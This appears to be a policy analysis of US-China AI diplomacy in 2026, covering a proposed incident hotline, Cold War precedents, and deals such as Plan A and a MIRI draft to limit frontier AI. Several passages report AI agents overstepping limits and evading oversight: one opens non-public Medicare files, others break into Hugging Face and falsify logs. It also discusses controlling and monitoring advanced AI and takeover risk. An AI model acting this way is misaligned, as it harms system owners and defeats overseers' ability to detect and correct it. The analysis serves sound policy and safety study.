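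The Shenzhen summit of 19 November added little in writing. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for human control of AI and closer coordination against its safety risks. The account presents this as Xi's view, and the only new agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It doesn't mention the incident channel. Trump and Xi also met President Putin of Russia that day, but none of the four points in their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), is about AI.

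The rest of what is known about the discussion of AI in Shenzhen comes from remarks to the press. Trump said that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day he announced "joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

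Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", in the wording of Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The American broadcaster VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

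| Commitment | Date | Where it appears | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks on AI | November 2023 | Both governments' summaries | How often to meet; the talks stopped after one round |
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Both governments' summaries | How either side would show that it complies |
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | September 2026 | Both governments' statements | Who attends, and how often |
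| Incident channel | September 2026 | Both governments' statements | What an incident is, and who answers |
| Minimum or joint guardrails | November 2026 | Trump's remarks | What they contain |
| Human involvement in major military action | November 2026 | Bessent's television interview | What "major" and "involved" mean |

Neither government appears to have reported a formal session of the new dialogue by 4 December, and it is unclear whether the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was meant to be the November round. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi will attend and they will meet there, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

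### Earlier lines between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The link opened in August 1963 and used teleprinters, because written messages are harder to misunderstand than phone calls and give leaders time to think. Each side wrote in its own language and encrypted its messages with a commercial machine and random key tapes, so neither had to reveal the codes it used elsewhere. Operators sent test messages around the clock.

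The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war. A warning about a runaway AI agent would likewise explain an alarming event before the other side misreads it.

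By 1972, the American and Soviet navies were following each other so closely that ships had collided. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement that year, they promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to stop aiming weapons at each other's ships in mock attacks, and to signal their intentions. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met regularly to review incidents. The agreement did not limit the number of ships. Serious incidents became less common, and the navies kept meeting in years when relations were otherwise very bad, probably because the officers worked with little publicity.

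The naval agreement is a better model than the hotline for most AI incidents, which will be technical and too minor to involve a president. It shows that rivals can make dangerous encounters safer without first agreeing on limits to each other's strength. But AI developers may not know where their agents have gone, a problem the naval agreement did not have to address because captains knew where their ships were.

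American and Chinese forces have had telephone lines and safety rules for years, but Chinese officials have often failed to answer. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in April 2001, the US ambassador couldn't reach Chinese officials for hours. Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

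There are several possible reasons for the silence. Chinese officers can rarely speak for their government before the leadership has settled its position, and refusing a call is a way to show anger. Beijing has also long suspected that rules for safe encounters mainly help American forces operate near China's coast. Chinese officials could similarly come to see an AI channel as a way for American companies to take more risks and apologise afterwards.

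Military contacts have improved this year. In September, the two governments agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and that maritime safety talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Senior commanders are meeting again after a two-year freeze. But the two militaries had still not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. The meetings are a good sign, but officials scheduled them in advance while relations were good, so they don't show that anyone would answer a call right after an accident.

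### Designing the channel

Neither government has published rules for the AI channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says the channel's value depends on whether the text defines an "incident" and on who staffs each end. He asks whether an incident would be a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, which would each require different officials.

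Experts who spoke to VOA proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer calls but miss an agent that had entered a hospital network and not yet damaged anything, when a warning would be most useful. Triolo's threshold would include that agent, but also many trivial cases. A workable compromise might cover any unauthorised access to government, health, power, finance or communications systems, and any agent that its developer can't stop, wherever it is.

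Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. An incident channel is better suited to accidents, because no government will announce its own attack. But a government might report an attack by criminals operating from its territory, and could answer a question about one.

Triolo argues that each government would first need a domestic system that obliges major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing laws only partly do this. California's 2025 frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of such an incident is aimed at catastrophes, so an agent that reads confidential files without hurting anyone would probably fall outside it. China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents set much shorter deadlines,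 but they apply to the organisation that suffers the incident, so it is unclear whether a Chinese developer would have to report that its own agent had broken into an American network.

Technical staff should answer the channel, with permission to reply before their political leaders have agreed on a position. Triolo suggests that they could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. CAISI, which tests models, is an obvious American candidate, but it would need night staff and the power to collect incident reports. So far, AI has come up in talks led by Bessent and He Lifeng, who also negotiate tariffs. If they controlled the channel too, a trade dispute could shut it down. The governments should also assign the job to an office instead of a trusted individual. Trump replaced the White House's cyber director this autumn, according to KJZZ, and a channel that depended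 on the previous director would have had to start again.

A first message can be short and incomplete. It should identify the affected system, the time of access, the network addresses and accounts the agent used, whether the agent is still running, and how to block it. The sender doesn't need to reveal the model's weights, its training methods or the test it was taking. A warning may still expose a flaw in widely used software, which either government's hackers could exploit before companies repair it. The two sides could agree to share such details only with the affected organisation and the software's maker. But Washington would have trouble relying on this, because Chinese rules require companies to tell the industry ministry about flaws in their products within two days. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

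The next table shows one possible set of rules. The deadlines run from the moment the sender's government learns of the incident.

| Incident | Who makes contact | Deadline | When leaders hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent read confidential files but has stopped | Technical staff | 24 hours | In a regular summary |
| An agent is still active in the other country's systems | Technical staff, with diplomats informed | 1 hour | If it disrupts an essential service |
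| A thief or a leak has released a dangerous closed model | Technical staff and law enforcement | 24 hours | If criminals are likely to use it soon |
| An agent has reached nuclear command systems, or its actions could look like a military attack | Military line and leaders' offices together | Minutes | Immediately |

The last row follows Sisson's advice that leaders should hear quickly about incidents involving nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, when they promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that could detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

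### Why an early warning is more believable

A guilty government can also claim that an attack was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted in The Straits Times, that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. Timing is part of the answer, as an invented example shows.

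Suppose that Chinese officials find an American agent in a power company's network and, from past experience, think there is a 40% chance that Washington sent it. An innocent American government with a working channel would have warned them before they found the agent in 60% of cases. A guilty one, which wants the agent to stay hidden, would have done so in only 5%. If a warning did arrive, the probability of a deliberate attack falls to

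$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.05}{0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.6} \approx 5\%.$$

If no warning arrived, it rises to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.95}{0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 61\%.$$

A denial after the Chinese officials complain would change little, because a guilty government would also deny involvement. An early warning is therefore much more useful than an honest explanation a week later.

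A channel also makes silence more suspicious. Without one, the Chinese officials would have had no reason to expect a warning, and their estimate would have stayed at 40%. A channel could therefore do harm if American companies fail to tell Washington about their accidents, because Chinese officials may read the silence as evidence of an attack.

The example assumes that attackers rarely send early warnings. Once a channel was well established, an attacker might learn to send false ones, and the warnings would lose their value. Warnings would be easier to trust if the sender could do something that an attacker would be reluctant to do or that is easy to check, such as shutting the agent down at a time the other government chooses, or handing over the addresses of every computer the agent used.

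### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. Australia is an American ally and had no reason to think Washington had ordered the breach. Chinese officials who found an American AI agent in China's health records would be more likely to suspect espionage.

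A warning between governments has to go through four steps. The developer notices the incident, the developer tells its own government, officials decide whether it is serious enough to pass on, and they contact the other government. The total delay is

$$T = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{report}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{contact}}.$$

If the portal had been Chinese, and the US government had found out after the same 84 days and taken one more day to decide and make contact, the warning would have reached Beijing on day 85. An instant decision and a perfect hotline would have saved only one day. The other 84 days would have passed during the two steps inside the United States, before any official could have used the channel.

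The two dates don't show whether OpenAI took longer to notice the breach or to report it after noticing, and the remedy depends on the answer. If OpenAI noticed after a week, a law requiring a report within 24 hours would have brought the warning forward to day 9. If it noticed only after 80 days, the same law would have brought the warning forward to day 82, and better monitoring would have helped far more.

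Agents can interfere with monitoring. VOA cites a Reuters report that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A developer therefore needs records that its agents can't change, and the other government needs a way to ask questions when it finds the intruder first. A Chinese hospital that spotted an unknown agent could send the agent's network address through the channel, and American officials could ask each large developer whether the agent was theirs, which would help even if the developer had noticed nothing.

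The case also shows how the proposed definitions of an incident differ. Unauthorised access to a government portal meets Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, since an agent that opens files does not necessarily cause serious harm. If the two governments chose Chan's threshold, a Chinese version of the Medicare breach might never be reported through the channel.

### What minimum guardrails could contain

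The military pledge is the most important rule available and one of the vaguest. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval were enough, an officer could give it in the morning and leave hundreds of later decisions to machines.

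A person can also approve every strike and still have little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A useful definition of control would require that the person has the information, time and authority to refuse. Even that would be hard to check from outside. It would still be progress if both governments published the pledge in the same words, because officers and lawyers on each side could plan around it.

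Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank close to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries develop shared terms for AI risks. An incident channel can't work without them. An American engineer may use "loss of control" for an agent that ignores an instruction during a test, while a Chinese official may take it to mean an agent that nobody can shut down. A short bilingual list with an example for each term would be enough to start. CICIR's ties to the security services make American officials wary of it, but those ties also make its proposals more likely to reach people with influence.

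The exchange of testing methods that Bessent has proposed would start most safely with an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss or one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. American and Chinese testers could run the same tasks on it and compare results without learning anything secret about each other's best models. They would also learn whether they agree on what counts as a dangerous score. Differences in test set-up can change a model's score considerably, as the disputes over CAISI's results show. Tests about biological weapons would have to wait, because the questions and correct answers could help someone build one.

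Both governments also want to keep criminals and terrorists from using AI for serious attacks. In Washington, Xi spoke of guarding together against "the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to ChinaTechNews. The two countries could warn each other about groups that use AI to attack banks or hospitals, and each could protect unreleased models better against theft. Open-weight models are harder to deal with. Governments could ask developers to test these models for hacking and weapons skills before publishing them, and to delay any that did too well until software makers had fixed the flaws they could exploit. That would affect Chinese companies more than American ones, since they publish more of their best models. In return, Washington could offer to include Chinese hospitals and banks when American developers warn defenders about a new model's hacking skills.

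### Safety research that rivals can share

Some safety research would help a competitor build better products. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) assesses whether working together on a topic would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side a chance to do harm. It finds that methods for verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, may be suitable for cooperation.

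By the same reasoning, several methods relevant to the incidents of 2026 look fairly safe to share. They include keeping test agents off the open internet, making logs that an agent can't alter, and marking an agent's traffic so outsiders can tell who runs it. A Chinese developer that adopted them would be less likely to cause an accident, and its models would hardly get any closer to American ones. Details of how a particular agent escaped are more sensitive.

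Unofficial dialogues can prepare such exchanges when officials aren't meeting. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since 2019, and participants have worked on common definitions. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, leading scientists from China and the West met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. These groups can speak more freely than diplomats and have continued through several bad periods in relations. But they can't commit a government or a company, and AI agents have since done things the scientists warned about. Their agreements help negotiators by showing what informed people in both countries could accept, but they don't show that either government will accept it.

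### The case against talking

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation.

Others think Beijing benefits from the talks themselves. Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that this year's summits served China's goal "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". The article also notes that China's Foreign Ministry gave no details or timeline for the action plan agreed in Shenzhen. Some Chinese observers have the opposite worry. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling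 continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan suggests that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

According to Chow, former American officials reply that talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable argument, but China gains the same kind of insight, and it might gain more at first because most of the serious accidents made public this year involved American companies. Even so, the United States gives up little by having a channel, since it did not have to relax its chip controls to get one. The charge that China is playing for time also applies more to a long negotiation, during which its companies can catch up, than to a warning line that could start work within weeks. McGuire himself thinks dialogue could help both governments understand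 the risks and build some confidence.

A more serious objection is that leaders could point to a channel and a few guardrails as proof that they had dealt with AI, while their developers sped up. Judged by the criteria for healthy competition, an incident channel mainly reduces the risk of war. Washington could use it to tell Beijing about an escaped American agent, but that wouldn't make another escape less likely. Reducing that risk would take better safety practice and perhaps limits on development. Shared safety research would help, but only if companies used the results.

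Even supporters expect little from the first meetings. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Even so, the two presidents could get further in Miami. They could name the office that answers in each country, adopt a provisional definition of an incident and publish the military pledge in both languages. They could also agree to regular drills, in which one side reports an invented breach outside office hours and records how long the other takes to reply. None of these steps would require either government to reveal anything about its models.

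## Negotiating limits on frontier development

Shared limits on development might make escapes of AI agents rarer, which an incident channel can't do. Several researchers have drafted agreements under which both countries would limit AI development together. They disagree about whether the countries should keep building stronger AI at an agreed speed, stop until somebody knows how to make it safe, or build it in one shared project.

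### Plan A

The fullest proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project. This American non-profit also produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that ended in human extinction or in a few people holding power permanently. Plan A recommends a policy through a story told year by year from 2027 to 2040. It predicts what would follow from the policy, but it doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, explains that the six authors chose a story because they think most policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

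In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. AI systems would by then do all AI research, and each generation would quickly build a better one, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. In 2029 the American president proposes a deal to prevent this, and China accepts. Chinese leaders share American worries about job losses and loss of control, and they also fear what the United States might do to them if it got superintelligence first.

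The first year's rules are crude because they have to be easy to check. Companies that own large data centres or chip factories publish their big purchases and sales, starting with buyers of more than 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. Each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops, though companies can still run the models they already have. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Most other countries have joined too, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

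Development resumes in 2030 under four principles. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, explained them in a podcast interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

| Principle | What the members agree to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Buy time | AI improves every year, but without an intelligence explosion | Researchers get years, not months, to make AI safe |
| Research transparency | Companies publish almost everything about how they train models | Outsiders can spot dangerous methods and hidden loyalties built into a model |
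| Wide spread of AI | Other companies and countries catch up with the leader | No single company or government controls the strongest AI |
| Reversibility | Models improve mainly through more compute, in data centres that can go out of service again | If the deal fails, everyone returns roughly to where they started |

In the Plan A scenario, each country regulates its own companies and the other members check that it does, without a world regulator. The members also agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities. *Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) adds that the United States and China raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. Alexander wrote some of the scenario, though he is not one of its listed authors.

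In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, the members stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. For the next five years, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people want. Nobody has to trust these systems fully at first, because they run in guarded data centres whose connections are too slow for anyone to copy the models out, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander thinks these measures could control expert-level AI but not superintelligence. In 2040 regulators loosen the limits, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins.

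The weak point in this schedule is that the AI systems have to do most of the alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish it on their own in a decade. He thinks a billion honest AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed might need only a few years, but someone first has to establish that they are honest. If no one can, the pause can continue indefinitely. Even with Plan A in force, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

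A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. Even with the delay, real output in Plan A grows by about 50% in 2032, and fees on compute and robots fund a $45,000 dividend for every American adult that year. The AI Futures Project takes these figures from its own economic model and is unsure of them. Even if these figures are wrong, society could still benefit from AI during a slowdown, because existing models have many uses that nobody has put into practice. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that even if AI stayed at its 2026 level, it would change society over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

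Alexander's main reason for planning for superintelligence as early as 2040, despite the danger, is that agreements between rivals break down over time. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous model will eventually need too little hardware for anyone to find. And a long delay leaves people exposed to pandemics and wars that better AI might help prevent. In response to people who want a slower schedule, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says a slower one would be better if governments could achieve it.

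### Publishing the research

According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Customers' conversations would also stay private, but anyone in the world could read a company's training code, see the results of its experiments and run similar ones.

Ajeya Cotra knows how far current practice is from this. She works at METR, which recently assessed the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to justify every question in advance by connecting it to a particular danger, so it could ask about dangers it already knew of but could not simply ask a company to describe how it trains its models. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, the companies could black out parts of them, and for months only a handful of people at METR could discuss what they had learned.

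Cotra argues that with full transparency, outside scientists wouldn't have to know beforehand which facts would matter. Rules could also be simpler. Regulators now have to define a forbidden practice precisely enough to catch companies that look for loopholes, but if everyone could see the research, competitors would point out a breach of even a vague rule. And a company would find it harder to train a secret loyalty into a model that a government or an army depends on.

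Cotra calls this "a very tall order", since companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects governments to end up with a more limited system of outside auditors, which she thinks could accomplish a lot. It would still leave more doubt about whether people can trust the strongest models. METR itself does auditing, so Cotra has no obvious professional interest in preferring a system that would make auditors less necessary.

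Published research also reaches people who mean to misuse it. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers would probably find a method of producing superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres useless. He wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may tell each other, as the United States has done with radar and nuclear weapons. A member of the Plan A team answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew such a method, each could use it without the other noticing.

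Plan A only partly deals with this problem. The Consortium steers companies away from new algorithms and towards larger training runs, because algorithms, unlike data centres, can't be shut down once people know them. It also decides which published methods are too dangerous to use. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, points out that a country that left the deal could start using all the forbidden methods at once.

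### Who would hold the power

If companies publish their research and nobody can race ahead, dozens of developers in many countries reach the frontier. Kokotajlo expects that AI would then become an ordinary product with many equivalent brands, so no company could use its many AI systems to manipulate an election. This would balance power better than today's arrangement, in which a few American companies have the best models and promise to use them responsibly.

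Government power is a harder problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the devices used to check data centres would give officials physical access to nearly everything people ask AI to do. Plan A has an exemption for private use, in which companies keep no record of a customer's questions. But it caps worldwide capacity with a full privacy guarantee at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, one millionth of the 100 billion allowed with no privacy guarantee. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run on their own machines. A member of the Plan A team replied that the plan would still work without that ban and with much more private capacity. This matters for China too, because the ban would fall most heavily on Chinese companies.

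The private companies might lose control of their technology. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader argued that a government worried enough about superintelligence to strike this deal would not leave it in private hands. If both governments took over their AI companies, power would be spread across many countries but highly concentrated within each. According to the comment, Plan A has no scenario for this, although American law already gives a president some of the necessary authority.

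### The threat behind Plan A

The members also need a reason not to cheat, which in the story is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China builds its own in Canada. American chips stop working unless they regularly receive an encrypted message from China, and Chinese chips depend on American messages in the same way. If one country breaks the deal, the other destroys the violator's data centres. In Hamamoto's account, the rival moves to seize them and the owner destroys them to prevent this. The countries would agree on the offence and the punishment beforehand, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction each government guesses what would provoke sabotage.

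The threat has to work quickly, because compute keeps growing during the slowdown. By Forethought's reading of the plan's figures, the world has about 100 times as much AI compute in 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute grows by a factor of $C$, the explosion therefore speeds up by a factor of

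$$S = 5^{\log_{10} C}.$$

| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

The time available to respond to a violation would shrink in the same way. Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder piling up in a city that keeps fire outside its gates. A few days of arguing about ambiguous evidence might be too long in 2033 and certainly would be in 2040. A country that cheated could use the delay to copy its new model to other sites and defend its data centres with troops.

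Forethought's greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. Suppose the United States cheats in 2040, when it has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. If China destroys the American data centres, it will lose its own, and each country will be left with the chips it had in storage. Those chips match the two countries' shares of world compute before the deal, 80% for the United States and 8% for China. Retaliation would therefore cut China's compute from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. China would also lose most of its newest factories and robots, which the deal exposes to attack for the same reason. Given these losses, China would be tempted to race instead of retaliating.

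The same figures make the American threat more credible than the Chinese one, since destroying everything would restore a large American advantage. The arrangement would therefore restrain China more reliably than the United States, and Chinese negotiators would notice this. The threat works in both directions only if each government is convinced that an intelligence explosion could kill its own people, whoever starts it, and the next president may not believe this.

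Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could remove the hesitation by bombing, without human approval, the data centres of a country that cheats. That would contradict the pledge Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, to keep humans involved in major military action. A false alarm would also destroy much of both countries' economies.

Forethought's other suggestion is more attractive. Governments could stop the growth of compute and let AI improve slowly through better software, which would leave less room for a sudden jump in capability if the deal fails. The drawback is that the most efficient small models may reason in a form that nobody can follow, whereas large models can be built to reason in readable language. Secret projects could also get hold of software more easily than data centres. Forethought isn't sure which route is safer but would start with software, because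 governments could add data centres later but would find it very hard to remove them. That is a good reason not to build them yet, but it doesn't resolve Plan A's objection that a leaked discovery can't be taken back.

### Settling disputes and sharing the gains

Plan A is much less specific about how the two countries would settle a dispute. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think it's fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The president telephones Xi, they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement is meant to replace this kind of contest with a procedure. Without one, if the call failed, there would be no intermediate steps between shouting and the destruction of both countries' data centres.

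The Plan A team replies that openness and deterrence would be better than the present situation even if governments had to muddle through case by case. Kokotajlo compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who didn't trust each other were in constant contact about a common enemy. A similar arrangement on AI might have hundreds of officials on each side talking every week. But the wartime alliance broke up soon after the enemy was beaten, and an AI deal would also need both sides to keep believing in the danger, possibly for a decade in which nothing went badly wrong.

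China's reason to sign depends on whether it expects to fall behind. In the scenario, the United States is ahead and its lead will grow, so a deal that enforces a tie is good for Beijing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Chinese leaders will see themselves as losing, because China is ahead in batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity, and they may not see a lag of about eight months in AI as fatal. The Plan A team concedes that this would weaken China's motive but adds that it would strengthen America's, since whichever country expects to fall behind has more to gain from a deal.

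To get China's agreement, the United States would give Chinese companies free access to American research and accept a rise in China's share of world compute from 8% to 20%. Forethought fears that if the deal then broke down and the data centres were not destroyed, China might win the race because of its larger industrial base, and a single dictator could end up ruling the world. It still judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

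The gains from the slowdown would also be very uneven. In 2032, each American adult would receive $45,000, while people elsewhere would receive an average of $1,200. By 2035, those amounts would be about $1 million and $9,000, widening the gap from about 38 to 1 to more than 100 to 1. Hamamoto reports that this split was intended as a concession to political reality, not as a fair division. Beijing and the other members of the Consortium seem unlikely to accept it, and the deal needs their cooperation to prevent a third country from racing ahead.

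Unequal growth could upset the balance between the two countries. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%, so after ten years the American economy is about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start. The members therefore limit growth to one doubling a year and confine AI-driven industry to zones that all of them can inspect. By then, limits that began with a few AI companies would cover most of the economy.

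### A halt to progress towards superintelligence

In a November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose stopping frontier development before AI reaches the expert level at which Plan A pauses. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more than people accept from any other technology. Because rivals would soon overtake a country that stopped alone, they want the United States and China to stop together and bring in every other country.

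Their main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs.

| Training run or chip cluster | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | Approval in advance, and monitoring |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Illegal |
| More than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Legal only in a monitored data centre |

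The upper limit is strict enough to prohibit training DeepSeek's R1 (about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP) or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b (about $5 \times 10^{24}$) again, even though both models were well behind the frontier by 2026. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform about $8 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second at half their top speed in the usual 16-bit arithmetic. An unmonitored cluster of that size would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach $10^{24}$.

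Hardware limits alone would soon wear out. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today would fall below the monitoring threshold of $10^{22}$ after

$$\frac{\log 100}{\log 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years},$$

and the small cluster could then train it in a fortnight without telling anyone. A single invention can also do the work of years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing as two years of ordinary progress.

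For this reason the draft also forbids research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to check. Developers could still build AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would confirm that a company used only methods from an approved list, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to watch through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

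Restricting research is the most uncomfortable part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. An authoritarian government could use a list of AI researchers for other purposes. They reply that states already keep nuclear research secret, and that superintelligence on the present course might give one to ten people unmatched power. That is a fair comparison of dangers, but losing the right to publish would definitely harm scientists now, while the later harm it is meant to prevent is uncertain. Plan A would instead make nearly all AI research public. Both proposals treat algorithms as dangerous, but they differ on whether openness or prohibition is the better way to monitor them.

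An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and a technical body under it to coordinate the checks. Other powerful countries could join, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the Council small so that it can change the rules quickly, especially the training thresholds, which might have to fall as algorithms improve. While the Council has only two members, either could block any decision, which protects each from the other but leaves no way to break a deadlock. Every other country would have to obey rules that two governments made. Those that refused would first lose access to chips and then face sanctions, and the Council's members could take stronger action to disrupt a project that came close to superintelligence.

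Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up America's technological lead. A Chinese negotiator could complain that it would instead preserve that lead, because companies could go on using existing models. The United States would keep the better models it had already trained, and Chinese developers could never lawfully train their equals. The lag of four to eight months would no longer measure who is winning, but the difference in quality behind it could last for decades. The two sides could narrow that difference by giving Chinese users access to American models. The draft mentions access to AI infrastructure as a benefit for countries that join.

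The longer governments wait, the more the draft would have to change. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before anyone trains a model that can largely automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how companies run models as well as how they train them. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to drive its own development, a halt in 2027 would need some of the more intrusive controls the draft was meant to avoid.

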